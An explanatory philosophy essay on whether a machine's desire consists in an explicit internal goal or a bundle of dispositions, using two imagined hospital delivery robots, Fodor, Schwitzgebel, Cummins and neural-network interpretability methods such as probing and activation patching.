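# Explicit goals or distributed dispositions: what a machine's desire could consist in

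## What are explicit goals and dispositions?

A desire, or want, is a state that inclines a system to bring about what the desire is for. Someone who wants tea, for example, is inclined to get tea. Philosophers disagree about what such a state consists in. Some hold that a desire requires an inner representation of its object, so that wanting tea requires something in the head that stands for tea and steers the body toward it. Others hold that anyone who is ready to act in the ways that lead to tea already wants tea, whatever is in their head. The disagreement rarely matters for people, since those who act as if they want tea nearly always have thoughts of tea as well. It matters more for machines, because engineers can build two that pursue the same end by quite different internal means, and whether both want that end can then depend on which account of desire is correct.

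### What a desire does

Desires are usually identified by their effects. The example in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Desire* (2009) is Nora, who wants tea. She will typically make herself a cup, feel an urge if she has to wait, enjoy the thought of tea, keep thinking about it, and judge that tea would be a good idea. Theories of desire differ over which of these effects is essential. Some are based on pleasure, others on judgments of goodness, attention or learning from reward. On the most widely held theory, which is based on action, to desire something is to be disposed to do whatever one believes is likely to bring it about. Without the reference to belief, this theory would absurdly imply that a woman who stutters wants to stutter, since she has a tendency to act so as to stutter.

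A belief is like a statement, which is wrong if it doesn't match the world, whereas a desire is more like a command, which calls for the world to change. Levine (2026), in *Math for AI safety*, illustrates the difference with a drone that can deliver a pizza or a bomb, depending on its goal. If the drone is delivering a pizza and its map mislabels a highway as the delivery address, it will set the pizza down in traffic because its belief is false, even though its goal is harmless. An observer who saw only the landing might well blame the goal.

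### The job and the thing that does it

The list of the effects of Nora's desire doesn't settle what the desire is made of. Functionalists, the philosophers who define mental states by what they do, deliberately separate what a state does from what it is made of. Their stock example, set out in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Functionalism* (2004), is pain, defined as the state that bodily injury tends to cause and that tends in turn to cause anxiety, wincing and a desire to be out of it. In humans, the activity of certain nerve fibers, the C-fibers, might play this role, while in an android a quite different state might play it. Whatever physical or computational state plays the role is its realizer. Biologists similarly count anything that circulates an organism's blood as a heart, whatever its tissue.

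Functionalists disagree about what the word "pain" names. Role functionalists say it names the property of having some state that plays pain's causal role. Realizer functionalists say it names the state itself, so pain in humans is C-fiber activity. The same question arises for desire. Nora's wanting tea could be her having some state that plays the causal role of wanting tea, or it could be the particular brain state that plays that role.

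A description of the role desire plays can leave open whether one compact state fills that role or many small ones fill it together. It can also settle the question in advance by requiring that a desire represent its goal. Much of the disagreement about machine desire is about how to describe the role.

### Two delivery robots

Suppose two robots carry parcels through the same hospital, from the loading bay to the pharmacy.

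The planner has a map in its memory, with one place marked as the destination. At each junction, it forecasts where each available move would take it and makes the move whose forecast best matches the destination.

The cue-follower has a list of rules instead of a map. Each rule pairs something its sensors can detect with an action. The rules tell it to follow the blue line at the bay door, turn left at the fire extinguisher, go around any trolley blocking the way and find the line again, and stop at the green counter and open the hatch. No rule mentions the pharmacy. The robot registers the green counter when the counter comes into view, but until then nothing in the robot stands for it.

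A visitor who walked behind either machine would see the same route and the same detours, ending at the same counter.

Both designs are common. Lecture notes from the University of Maryland, Baltimore County, distinguish simple reflex agents, which follow condition-action rules and keep no memory of the past, from agents that hold information about desirable situations and take future events into account. Blair (2018), in the lecture slides *Agent Types*, notes that some people use the term "reflex agent" as a put-down, but that these agents can do surprisingly sophisticated things.

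In *Inexplicit Information*, Cummins (1986) imagined a case similar to the cue-follower, in which directions to his house consist only of left and right turns and counts of intersections and houses. Someone who follows them from the right front door will reach his house. Yet the directions don't contain its location, and nobody could work it out from them without walking the route or tracing it on a map. The information is partly in the directions and partly in the streets. Similarly, the cue-follower's rules lead to the pharmacy only because of how the hospital is laid out.

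### What makes a goal explicit

An explicit goal is an internal state that is distinguishable from the rest of the system, represents an end, and guides the system's choice of actions toward that end. The planner's destination mark meets all three conditions. An engineer can find the mark and move it to the laundry without changing the map or the forecasting. The mark represents the pharmacy as the place to reach, and the planner uses it at every junction to choose which way to go.

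The distinguishability condition excludes a goal that is only a summary of everything the machine does. A state spread over many parts can still meet the condition, as long as an engineer can pick it out and change it.

Applying the content condition requires specifying the end precisely. Nora's desire for tea could be a desire to own a cup of tea or to drink one, now or some day, and different events would satisfy each. The planner's mark represents a place. If the hospital wants the parcel to reach a pharmacist's hands, that is a further end, and the planner may contain nothing that represents it.

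The use condition matters most. The planner's map also shows the laundry and the canteen, and the planner uses that information to find its way, but it doesn't score its moves against either room as a target, so neither room meets the condition. A note reading "pharmacy" in a log file that the robot never opens would fail even more clearly.

Cummins's main example shows how easily this condition can be overlooked. The philosopher Daniel Dennett reported a programmer's complaint about a rival's chess program: "It thinks it should get its queen out early." The complaint was useful because an opponent could count on chasing that queen around the board, but nothing in the program amounted to "I should get my queen out early." Cummins described several ways a program could come to play like this. Perhaps it checks moves by its weaker pieces first and rates aggressive moves highly, so that early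 in the game, when few aggressive moves exist, it keeps passing over those pieces and moving the queen. Perhaps its tactics for holding the center are poor, and good opponents force the queen out. Or perhaps the program does contain an instruction to bring the queen out early. Even then, Cummins argued, the chess player merely executes the instruction, much as a rubber band "executes" the rule of stretching when someone pulls it. The instruction may be stored on a disk, but it is there for the software that runs the chess program to use, and the chess player can't reason with it. Storing a written goal somewhere in a machine is therefore not enough to make it an explicit goal of that machine.

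### Dispositions, and bundles of them

A disposition is a tendency to act or react in a certain way under certain conditions. A glass is fragile because it tends to shatter when something strikes it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Dispositions* (2006) calls the blow the stimulus and the shattering the manifestation. A glass can be fragile without ever breaking. On the usual view, it stays fragile even inside packing material that would keep a blow from breaking it, which is why philosophers have had trouble with defining fragility as "it would break if struck." A person can likewise have a desire without acting on it. Someone can crave a mango all afternoon and do nothing about it because there are none in the house and the shop is too far away.

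A thing's dispositions can usually be explained by what it is made of. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Propositional Attitudes* gives the example of a rubber band, which stretches and springs back because of its material constitution. Philosophers call this underlying structure the categorical basis of the disposition.

A disposition bundle is a set of dispositions that together favor an end, though no single state represents that end. The cue-follower has such a bundle, which includes dispositions to turn at the extinguisher and to go around trolleys. Neither of these represents the pharmacy, but the bundle as a whole gets parcels there.

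The planner has dispositions too, and it tends to turn left at the extinguisher as reliably as the cue-follower does. The robots differ in the categorical basis of this tendency. The planner tends to turn left there partly because of its destination mark, while the cue-follower does so because of a rule about extinguishers.

### Two questions, and how their answers combine

Whether a machine wants something depends on two questions that people often treat as one. The first is what it takes to have a desire, which is a philosophical question that measurement alone will not settle. The second is what the particular machine contains and how it would behave, which is an empirical question.

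Three philosophical accounts of desire matter most for machines. Representationalism holds that a system desires something only if it has an internal representation of that thing which plays the right causal role. Dispositionalism holds that the right pattern of dispositions is enough. Interpretationism holds that a system has whatever desires best explain and predict its behavior. *AI Wellbeing* (Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini, 2025) groups the last two together as "representationally lightweight" because neither requires any particular inner structure. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy draws the same contrast by calling representationalism deep and dispositionalism superficial, meaning that dispositionalism treats desire as a matter of how a creature behaves.

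| What wanting takes | Planner (explicit goal) | Cue-follower (disposition bundle only) |
|---|---|---|
| Representationalism: a representation of the end, in the right causal role | Wants to reach the pharmacy | Doesn't want to |
| Dispositionalism: the right pattern of dispositions | Wants to, if its pattern is right | Wants to, if its pattern is right |
| Interpretationism: the desire that best explains and predicts behavior | Wants to, if that explains it best | Wants to, if that explains it best |

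The "ifs" in the lower rows may not be met. Dispositions include what a robot would do in situations that never arise, so two robots could behave identically on every delivery and still have different dispositions. Interpretationists also need a test that rules out desires in thermometers. Dennett's test, as Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini report it, is that talk of beliefs and desires must explain the system better than treating it as a physical object or an artifact would. The cue-follower might fail that test for anyone who has its rule list. On a theory that ties desire to pleasure, neither robot would have desires unless it could feel something.

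Some authors settle the philosophical question by definition. *Can AI systems have free will?* (2026) defines desires as representations of a target state to be achieved, or as rankings of such states. Under that definition, the cue-follower has no desires, and no study of its behavior could show otherwise.

### Looking inside a trained network

The builders of the two robots know what is inside them. Most current AI is different because its abilities come from neural networks, programs that turn an input into an output through many layers of simple arithmetic. A network's weights are the numbers that fix how strongly each unit affects the next. Training adjusts them bit by bit until the outputs score well, and after that they normally stay fixed. The activations are the numbers the network computes while it processes a particular input, and they change with every input. In *Understanding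 AI from the Inside*, a survey of research on the inner workings of networks, Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) write, "We specify how models learn, but not what they learn." *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Batson and colleagues, 2025) mentions an odd result of such training, image networks that recognize fish by the fingers of the fishermen holding them.

Engineers often train robots and game-playing systems by reinforcement learning. The system tries actions and receives a numerical reward, and the training procedure changes the network's weights so that well-rewarded actions become more likely. The result is a policy, a mapping from situations to actions. A policy describes only what the agent does, so the planner and the cue-follower could have the same one. We can't infer what the network represents from the reward either, because the training procedure uses the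 reward, and the finished network need not represent it or the goal the engineers had in mind when they chose it.

To find out what a network represents, researchers look for features, which are patterns in its activations that correspond to something a person can name. They seldom find one neuron per feature. As Sharkey and colleagues explain, single neurons tend to respond to several unrelated things, and a feature may involve a great many neurons. The word "distributed" can therefore mislead, because a destination that a network encodes across a thousand neurons can still be an explicit goal, provided the pattern as a whole is distinguishable, stands for the destination and helps choose the actions. A disposition bundle contains no such pattern.

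A probe is a small model that researchers train to read information from another network's activations. Suppose a probe can identify, from a trained delivery robot's activations, that the robot is on its way to the pharmacy. The activations then contain that information, but Sharkey and colleagues caution that probes detect correlations, which need not be causal. A trained cue-follower might pass the same test only because the corridors to the pharmacy look different from those to the laundry.

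Testing the use condition therefore requires an intervention, in which researchers change the activations and observe the effect. In activation patching, one of the techniques that *Unboxing the Black Box* (2025) reviews, they replace some of a network's activations, for instance with activations from another run. If they copy the suspected destination pattern from a laundry run into a pharmacy run and the robot heads for the laundry, the pattern affected where it went. In steering, researchers instead add a chosen pattern to the activations. According to *Mechanistic Interpretability for Neural Networks* (2026), changing a feature that is truly a cause should change behavior in a predictable way. The same review calls steering fragile, because the effect varies with the layer and the strength, and the added pattern can accidentally activate a correlated feature.

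A language model is a neural network whose basic training is to predict the next piece of a text. An agent built on one can have an explicit goal stored outside the network as readable text. Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini discuss agents that Park and colleagues made in 2023 by wrapping a language model in a program that stores memories and plans as English sentences. One agent, a resident of a simulated town, started with a description that included the goal of planning a Valentine's Day party. The program fed that goal to the model along with a summary of recent memories, and the agent went around inviting every resident and asking what activities they would like. The stored sentence is distinguishable, it is about the party, and the program uses it to choose what the agent does, so we can find this goal without a probe. We still don't know from this whether the network that processes the sentence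 contains any explicit goals itself.

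## Why might a desire require an explicit goal?

The best-known case for representationalism comes from the philosopher Jerry Fodor. *Methodological Solipsism Considered as a Research Strategy in Cognitive Psychology* describes the theory behind his case, that beliefs and desires are relations between an organism and its mental representations. Suppose Cynthia gets up from the couch to fetch a beer from the fridge. Fodor's argument about her goes roughly as follows.

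1. Desires have contents. Cynthia's desire is about something, namely having a beer.
2. Desires cause actions in virtue of their contents. Cynthia's desire takes her to the fridge because it is a desire for beer. A desire for fresh air would have taken her to the window.
3. A content can't move anyone by itself. Cynthia's having a beer is only a possible state of affairs, and while she is on the couch it isn't even actual. Something physical inside her has to carry the content and do the pushing.
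4. Only a tokened representation could do both. A token is a particular occurrence of a symbol, as each "beer" on a shelf of labeled bottles is a token of the same word.
5. So whenever a desire causes an action, the agent contains a tokened representation of what it desires.

Fodor's model for the fourth step was the computer. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Language of Thought Hypothesis* (1998) explains, a computer handles symbols purely by their form, yet with the right rules the results make sense. A program can turn "P and Q" into "P" without using the meanings of the letters, and it will never derive a falsehood from a truth. If brains contain something like sentences, whose physical forms correspond to their meanings, then one thought can cause another in a way that fits what both are about. Fodor called this system of inner sentences a language of thought. On his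 view, a belief and a desire can share a sentence and differ in what the system does with it. "I have a beer" is a belief if perception produced it and the system reasons from it, and a desire if the system acts to make it true.

The fourth step is also the easiest to attack, because it rests on the lack of a better explanation and a good rival explanation would undo it. The second step has critics too. In *Does Semantics Run the Psyche*, Bogdan (1989) granted that some trains of thought are driven by their contents but questioned whether cognition in general is.

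### Core cases and derivative ones

Fodor summarized the argument in a slogan, which Chandler (2000), in *On Being Inexplicit*, quotes from Fodor's 1987 book *Psychosemantics*: "No Intentional Causation without Explicit Representation." "Intentional" here means "having content", not "on purpose". The slogan applies only to desires that are causing something. People can still ascribe desires where there is no such representation, provided they don't expect those ascriptions to explain anything.

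Fodor compared this to what happened with water. People once called all sorts of liquids water. Chemists then found that H2O makes the stuff quench thirst, so pure H2O became the core case, and other samples count as water only derivatively. Fodor expected psychology to do the same for desire. In the core cases, an internal representation would help cause the action. In the derivative cases there would be no such representation, and saying that the system wants something would be at best loose talk. But Fodor was predicting what psychologists would find, whereas chemists had already discovered H2O when they reclassified muddy water.

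Dennett's chess program seems to believe that it should get its queen out early. The standard reply to this example uses a related distinction between rules and data. A computer can't store every rule it follows as a sentence, because something has to be built in to read the sentences. But the data the rules operate on must be explicit, since a machine can't manipulate a symbol it doesn't contain. By this reasoning, the cue-following delivery robot wants to reach the pharmacy only derivatively, because its rules never operate on anything that stands for the pharmacy.

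This restriction has the advantage of excluding planets. They move in accordance with Kepler's laws, but no representation of those laws helps to move them, so they don't believe the laws or want to obey them. The restriction is harder to accept for living things. Chandler discusses a fungus with an internal trigger that makes it produce a small loop when a roundworm rubs against it, and the loop strangles the worm. Nothing in the fungus represents a dead worm, but Chandler is willing to say that it tacitly wants to kill the worm, because killing worms is what the loop is for. That explains why the fungus has such a mechanism at all. But Fodor was asking what produces the loop now, and the trigger explains that without a desire.

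### Systematic and open-ended thought

Fodor also argued from the open-ended range of thoughts people can have. Few people have come across a sentence about a lake of melted gold on the moon, but any English speaker understands it and will probably judge it false at once. A finite brain can't store a separate thought for every such sentence, but it could build thoughts from a finite stock of parts, as speakers build sentences from words.

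Thought also seems to be systematic: anyone who can think that John loves the girl can think that the girl loves John. Fodor and his co-author Zenon Pylyshyn contrasted knowing a language with memorizing a phrase book. A tourist might learn to order coffee with milk and sugar in Turkish but be unable to say anything else, while native speakers don't have isolated abilities like this. Inference shows the same pattern, since we don't find people who can infer A from "A and B" but can't infer C from "A and B and C." These patterns would be explained if thoughts were built from reusable parts.

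The evidence here is mostly about language, so the argument needs a premise connecting language to thought. *Some Remarks on Jerry Fodor's Arguments for a Language of Thought* identifies this as the premise that to understand a sentence is to grasp the thought it conveys. McLaughlin (2009) reports in *Systematicity redux* that some critics denied that thought is systematic at all, and others professed not to understand the claim. McLaughlin thinks the claim is clear and true.

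Both arguments apply partly to desire. People can want things that nobody has wanted before, and someone who can want John to love the girl can surely also want the girl to love John. But an animal could be thirsty without being able to want much else, and then there would be no open-ended ability to explain. The two delivery robots differ in a similar way. An engineer can send the planner anywhere on its map by moving one mark, but would have to write the cue-follower a new list of rules for each destination. So the arguments give us reason to expect explicit goals in systems that readily take on new ends, and much less reason to expect them in systems with one fixed end. Even for people, they show only that we have the parts to build a representation of an end, and we might still act on some desires without building one.

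### The evidence from psychology

Jake Quilty-Dunn and Eric Mandelbaum, two philosophers who published a critique of dispositionalism in 2018, relied more on experiments. In one, psychologists asked people to make a pile of cards from a deck. Those asked for the spades and clubs were much faster and made fewer mistakes than those asked for the non-diamonds and non-hearts, although the two piles contain the same cards. Quilty-Dunn and Mandelbaum think this is because people in the second group represent the task using negations, so they recognize a spade as a spade and then have to translate that into those terms. A dispositionalist would only be restating the result by saying that one group is disposed to sort quickly and the other slowly.

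In another experiment, on unconscious inference, people read "If there is a 3 then there is an 8," and the researchers then flashed a 3 too briefly for them to notice. This made them respond faster to an 8. Flashing an 8 did not make them respond faster to a 3, which suggests that the mind was applying a rule to the form of the sentence.

Quilty-Dunn and Mandelbaum rely most on cognitive dissonance, the discomfort people feel when their beliefs clash. In a 1959 study, participants did a dull task, turning knobs, and then agreed to tell the next participants that it was fun. Those paid $1 for this later reported liking the task more than those paid $20. The usual explanation is that lying for so little clashed with their belief that they were good people, and they removed the clash by coming to believe that the task had been fun. Quilty-Dunn and Mandelbaum take such results to show that beliefs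 are particular states that act on one another according to psychological laws. They also point out that a rumor people reject because of its source can become more convincing to them over time, and ask why a disposition would grow stronger if nobody exercises it.

All this evidence is about belief, and Quilty-Dunn and Mandelbaum only assume that other attitudes work similarly. The card experiment is the easiest to extend to desire. They describe the two groups as having different beliefs about their task, but we could equally say that both groups had the same end under different descriptions, and that the description affected how well they pursued it. Desires depend on descriptions in other ways too. Oedipus wanted to marry Jocasta but didn't want to marry his mother, although Jocasta was his mother. This would make sense if he had two separate representations of her.

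In some dissonance research, people rank a set of albums and then choose one of two they ranked about equally. They later rank the chosen album higher and the other lower. The shift is larger in people with a form of amnesia that prevents them from forming new explicit memories. Preferences evidently change in regular ways without conscious reasoning, but that doesn't show that a preference is a representation. Similarly, the Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science reports that believing a cigarette contains nicotine relieves a smoker's cravings more than the nicotine does. That effect depends on the content of a belief, and the craving itself might be something simpler.

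The inference experiment applies least well to desire. Someone who believes "A and B" is ready to believe A, but wanting two things together doesn't always mean wanting each one. A person can want a gin and tonic without wanting tonic on its own.

A dispositionalist could accept all these findings and say that representations explain why people have the dispositions that make up their beliefs and desires. Quilty-Dunn and Mandelbaum reject this compromise, arguing that if the best explanation of how beliefs behave is that they are representations, then beliefs are representations. The disagreement is close to the dispute over whether "pain" names a role or the state that fills it. Further experiments on people are unlikely to settle it, and they could not tell us what is inside a robot.

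### Which representation did the causing?

Eric Schwitzgebel, a philosopher who defends dispositionalism about belief, argues in *Representational Realism and the Problem of Tacit Belief* (2025) that what he calls "industrial-strength" representationalism requires far more detail than a mind is likely to contain. On this view, believing something normally requires a representation with exactly that content, which is either present or absent, with few borderline cases. The view also holds that beliefs and desires produce rational actions by interacting in virtue of their contents, and that each action comes from specific beliefs and desires rather than very similar ones.

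Schwitzgebel's (2023) example of Cynthia, in *Dispositionalism, Yay! Representationalism, Boo!*, is a problem for this last claim. Cynthia goes to the fridge believing that there is beer in it, but she also believes that there is beer in the fridge door, that there are at least three bottles of Lucky Lager in the kitchen, and that there is something cheap to drink in the usual place. If her beliefs can vary in nine respects, such as location, brand and number, with ten possibilities for each, she has a billion of them. Schwitzgebel calls the difficulty of saying which one or more of these caused her to go to the fridge the Problem of Causal Specification. The same problem arises for her desire, which might have been for a beer, a cold beer, a Lucky Lager, or anything with alcohol in it. Schwitzgebel thinks it is a mistake to expect an exact answer, just as it would be to look for the one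 sentence that correctly states the cause of the First World War.

For some systems, however, the question has an exact answer. The planner took its route because of the one mark on its map. So the objection makes it implausible that human desires are generally specific representations, but it doesn't show that a desire can't be one. We would have to find out whether a trained network's goals are more like the planner's or more like Cynthia's.

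Representationalists can reply that Cynthia has one map-like representation of her kitchen, which shows where the fridge is and a vague number of bottles in its door. The billion sentences would all be partial descriptions of this map, so nobody would have to choose between them. Schwitzgebel answers that too much follows from a rich map. If it contains a triangle, it follows that the triangle's angles add up to 180 degrees, but someone who knows no geometry doesn't believe this just because they have the map. People also can't attend to all of such a map at once, so some part of it would have to guide the action, and we would again have to ask which part. Cynthia also knows that there is ketchup in the fridge and that the kitchen table came from Ikea. If she has a separate map for each topic, she again has billions of representations. If she has one map of everything, it is active whatever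 she does, and it no longer makes sense to say that she retrieved one representation and not another.

The map reply works better for desire. A map shows how things are, so a system that wants something also needs a mark on the map, and even a very detailed map might have only one mark. If the planner's mark is on the pharmacy, we can describe its goal as the pharmacy or as the room with the green counter, and both descriptions pick out the same mark. But a bare mark can't distinguish wanting to reach the pharmacy from wanting to reach that room, whatever it happens to be, and Oedipus's desires did make distinctions of this kind.

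Another reply is that Cynthia stores a few contents and derives the rest on demand. If she has stored that there are four bottles of Lucky Lager in the fridge door, she can quickly work out that there is beer in the fridge, and that there are fewer than five bottles, fewer than six, and so on forever. Philosophers call the derived beliefs tacit. Schwitzgebel objects that this view credits people with beliefs they don't have. A number is divisible by 3 only if the sum of its digits is, so anyone who knows this rule can derive in a moment that 112 isn't divisible by 3, but most of them didn't believe it until they did the sum.

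Schwitzgebel also doubts that anyone could find out which beliefs are stored. Quilty-Dunn and Mandelbaum are more hopeful, and predict that someone who has stored the belief that there are eight planets will confirm it faster than the derived belief that there are fewer than 127. They concede that speed is an imperfect guide, because remembering an old password can take longer than making an easy inference. Schwitzgebel worries that such differences would be hard to separate from the time people need to process the words.

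Derivation needs a further limit for desires. Someone who wants a filling can work out that the dentist will hurt them without wanting to be hurt. People derive desires only for the means to what they want, as when Cynthia wants a beer and therefore wants to get to the kitchen. Even with that limit, the reply is hard to reconcile with Fodor's claim that merely derivable attitudes explain nothing. If Cynthia's stored desire was for a Lucky Lager, her desire for a beer would be merely derivable, yet "she wanted a beer" would still be a good explanation of why she got up.

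### Representations spread over many units

Representationalists don't have to believe in inner sentences. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy treats Fodor's view as only one strand of representationalism, and many philosophers accept mental representations but reject a language of thought or stay neutral about it. On a weaker version, a pattern spread over thousands of neurons or artificial units could stand for beer. The pattern could vary in strength over time, and it might not translate exactly into any English sentence.

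Schwitzgebel (2022), in *Dispositionalism vs. Representationalism*, accepts that a complex distributed process might count as storing a representation, but thinks this leaves representationalists with a dilemma. If they say the representation is there whenever the system has the right dispositions, they are really dispositionalists using misleading language. If they say how the system must be built, then the more they specify, the more likely they are to be wrong. Whether the second option succeeds depends on what science finds. In an earlier post, *Dispositionalism vs Representationalism* (2016), Schwitzgebel promised to abandon dispositionalism if researchers ever identify the structure that people have when they believe their daughter is at school.

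The weaker view still requires an explicit goal, which is a distinguishable state that represents the end and that the system uses. This adds something to dispositionalism, because the cue-follower has no such state even if it has all the right dispositions. The weaker view is also less likely to be wrong than Fodor's, because it allows the state to be a sentence, a mark on a map or a pattern of activity.

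It is less clear how much "uses" should require. Dennett's definition of explicit representation, which Chandler quotes, requires a physically structured object in the functionally relevant place and a mechanism for reading it. Chandler notes that philosophers generally want to exclude the connection weights of a neural network, because the network can't reason with whatever information the weights hold. Activations are better candidates, since later parts of the network take them as input. The cognitive scientist David Kirsh set a stricter standard, under which information isn't explicit if the system needs much time or computation to extract it. By that standard, if researchers could recover a goal from a network only with a large and elaborate probe, the goal wouldn't be explicit unless the network could extract it more easily.

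## Why might dispositions be enough for a desire?

Suppose a father wants his daughter to do well in school. He encourages her and doesn't interrupt her homework. He feels good when he hears of her successes, gets anxious when she seems to be slacking, and daydreams about how well she might do. He plans around her schooling and would reject the idea of her dropping out for a career in fashion. Schwitzgebel (2024), in *A Dispositionalist Approach to Desire and Valuing*, holds that having the desire is just being disposed to do, feel and think these things. A representationalist would say instead that the desire causes them. The father may well also have an inner representation of his daughter's success, and Schwitzgebel allows in *Dispositionalism vs. Representationalism* that manipulating representations may be how people come to have such dispositions. But on the dispositionalist view, a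 creature that acquired them in another way would want the same thing.

### Matching a profile

*A Dispositional Approach to Attitudes* (Schwitzgebel, 2012) gives a general account of attitudes, including desires, beliefs, fears and gratitude. On this account, to have an attitude is mainly to have dispositions that fit a stereotype of that attitude, closely enough and in the right respects. The stereotype is the cluster of properties people would regard as characteristic of someone with the attitude, even if they hadn't thought about it before. Few people have considered what a nerdish love of squid involves, for example, but most could guess that it includes pictures of squid on the wall and strong feelings about how squid compare with octopuses. Some attitudes have further conditions. For instance, nobody can know something false, whatever their dispositions.

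The relevant dispositions are to behave in certain ways, to have certain conscious experiences, and to enter other mental states, such as plans. They hold only when other things are equal. For example, a father disposed to encourage his daughter to do her homework won't do so if the house is on fire.

Earlier dispositionalists mostly defined desires in terms of behavior alone. In *Psychologism and Behaviorism*, Block recounts a standard objection to this approach by the philosophers Roderick Chisholm and Peter Geach. Someone who wants an ice cream cone will tend to take one only if they realize it is an ice cream cone, and only if they don't care more about something else, such as not owing anyone a favor. What a desire disposes a person to do therefore depends on their other mental states, which a purely behavioral definition leaves out.

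Schwitzgebel's account might seem circular, because it explains desires partly by plans and beliefs, and explains those partly by desires. We can avoid the circularity by defining all these states together, using a method that the philosopher David Lewis used. We write down all the theory's claims about how the states lead to one another, to behavior and to experience. We then replace the name of each state with a variable, and say that a creature has these states if something about it fits the whole network of connections. *Superficialism About Belief, and How We Will Decide That Robots "Believe"* describes the terms for states such as plans as placeholders in such a network, which ultimately connects only to behavior and experience.

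On this view, attitudes resemble personality traits. An extravert enjoys parties, makes friends easily and takes the lead in company, and we don't assume that the extraversion must be a further item inside them. Like traits, attitudes can overlap. Schwitzgebel once had a neighbor, Ethan, who owned an expensive new pickup truck but couldn't afford a four-year college. If Ethan generally lived as though the truck mattered more, we could say that he wanted the truck more, valued it more, or thought it more important. These three descriptions pick out nearly the same dispositions, even though the last describes a belief and philosophers usually separate beliefs sharply from desires.

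A craving can be a desire too, though a short-lived one. Someone who wants a beer now is disposed to go to the fridge, to plan the trip for the next commercial break, and to feel disappointed if there is no beer left. These dispositions vanish once the person has the beer. Schwitzgebel would call the feeling of craving without the rest of the pattern a "wraith" of a desire.

### Andi and the BetaHydrians

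Schwitzgebel calls an account of a property deep if it identifies the property with something that underlies and explains the surface phenomena, and superficial if it identifies the property with a pattern in those phenomena. Suppose loose matter came together by chance into an exact copy of a cat. It would be a cat on a superficial account that requires only fur, four legs and a tendency to chase mice, but not on a deep account that requires a cat to have cats for ancestors. For attitudes, Schwitzgebel counts behavior, experience and thought as part of the surface, but not brain states or low-level architecture.

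Deep and superficial accounts disagree when what is stored in someone's mind doesn't match how she is disposed to act and react. In one imaginary case, a brain scan finds that Andi has a stored sentence meaning that giraffes are born six feet tall, in just the form that some deep theory requires for belief. But if asked, Andi will guess that newborn giraffes are no more than three feet tall. Shown a picture of a giraffe the height of a man, she would assume that it wasn't a newborn, and she would be surprised if a zookeeper told her the truth. Schwitzgebel thinks that she plainly doesn't believe the stored sentence. A parallel case for desire would be a man who has "I have a beer" stored in the place where desires go, but who never fetches a beer, turns down the ones he is offered, and doesn't mind going without.

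Schwitzgebel imagines aliens, the BetaHydrians, who will give two ounces of gold for one of molybdenum. They feel a pleasant swelling in their shoulders when such a trade goes through, and they picture the praise they will get for bringing home a shipload. Nobody on Earth knows anything about their biology or how their minds work. Schwitzgebel expects that people would still say the BetaHydrians value molybdenum over gold, and would be right to say so even if the aliens turned out to be made entirely of balsa wood.

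Andi's case is the weaker of the two. Most representationalists require a representation to play the right causal role, and hers plays none, so they can agree that she doesn't believe the sentence. An explicit goal must likewise help to select actions, which rules out the man's idle beer sentence. Schwitzgebel responds by asking how far a given theory allows inner structure and dispositions to diverge. He bets that in the most extreme cases it allows, we will do better to judge by the dispositions. He adapted the two cases from a pair Lewis devised about pain, but thinks Lewis would probably have said that someone like Andi does believe the stored sentence.

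The BetaHydrians are harder for a representationalist to explain away. A representationalist could reply that creatures who plan trades and picture their homecoming must represent molybdenum somehow. That is very likely true of any creature we could meet, but Schwitzgebel stipulates that these balsa-wood aliens do not. He concedes that they are presumably physically impossible. But if we can coherently imagine them, having a representation is not part of what it means to value something, even if every creature that values anything has one.

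Schwitzgebel also argues from the purpose of words like "believe". Suppose Trina believes that plaid dungarees are hideous, while Jordan, who has the same dispositions but a very different inner architecture, only "schmelieves" it. We would soon want a word for what they share, since knowing it would help us choose birthday presents for either of them, and this word would be more useful than "believes" or "schmelieves". The argument works for most everyday purposes, but an engineer who wants to send a delivery robot to a different room has good reason to care whether it contains a destination mark that they could move.

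### What the chess program has

Dennett describes a chess program that a rival programmer said "thinks it should get its queen out early," though nothing in the program represents that idea. Cummins distinguished several ways a system can contain information without representing it.

Information can be implicit in the order in which a program does things. A system for diagnosing faulty circuits might check the capacitors only after it has verified the power supply. Its reaching the instruction to check the capacitors then carries the information that the power supply is fine. Similarly, if a chess program tries its weaker pieces before its queen, the implicit assumption when it turns to the queen is that the other moves aren't aggressive enough.

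Information can also lie partly in the environment, as with the directions to Cummins's house. If good opponents exploit the program's poor tactics to force its queen out, getting the queen out early is really the opponent's goal, as Cummins remarked.

A system can also carry information just by executing a rule. Cummins compared a novice at fixing appliances with an expert. The novice believes that an unplugged appliance won't start, and infers that the plug is worth checking. The expert just checks the plug. If a computer stores the expert's rule in memory, where it can use the rule in reasoning, Cummins would say that it knows what to do. If the rule is only an instruction in the program, executing it gives the computer a disposition to check plugs, but no knowledge that it should check them.

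Cummins concluded that in none of these cases does the chess program think it should bring its queen out early, because beliefs have to be available as premises in reasoning and open to correction by evidence. A dispositionalist could agree, but on the grounds that the program has too few of the right dispositions. A player who really wanted the queen out would move a pawn to make way for it and would look for another route if a bishop was in the way, while the program might do neither.

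A chess program's dispositions would also depend on its mechanism. Against a weak opponent, the program with poor tactics might never move its queen early. The one that looks for aggressive moves would leave its queen alone if it could make them with its knights, while the one instructed to bring its queen out early would do so regardless. So a dispositionalist also has reason to look inside a machine, because the mechanism helps predict what it would do in games it hasn't yet played.

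Interpretationists have more reason to take the programmer's remark literally, because it helps opponents predict how the program will play. For a dispositionalist, a system has a desire if it has the right pattern of dispositions, whether or not calling that pattern a desire helps anyone make predictions. People's stereotypes determine which pattern counts as wanting something, but not whether a given system has that pattern.

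The two views also differ over experience. In a comment on *A Dispositionalist Approach to Desire and Valuing*, Schwitzgebel calls interpretationism a close cousin of dispositionalism, but says its standard versions don't give experience a prominent place. A second father might do and say everything the first one does, but feel a secret delight whenever his daughter fails an exam. An interpretationist who goes by behavior would have to say that he wants her to do well, but Schwitzgebel wouldn't say so, or at least not without qualification.

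### A machine that looks everything up

Block's paper contains the most famous counterexample to behavioral accounts of the mind. Block imagines a large, clever team of programmers listing every conversation that two people could type in an hour in which one person's lines make sense. The programmers might base those lines on what an imaginary Aunt Bertha would say. Each time someone types a sentence, the machine finds the listed conversations that match everything typed so far, picks one at random and types its next line. The machine would always reply sensibly, but Block said that it "has the intelligence of a toaster," because the programmers did all the thinking in advance.

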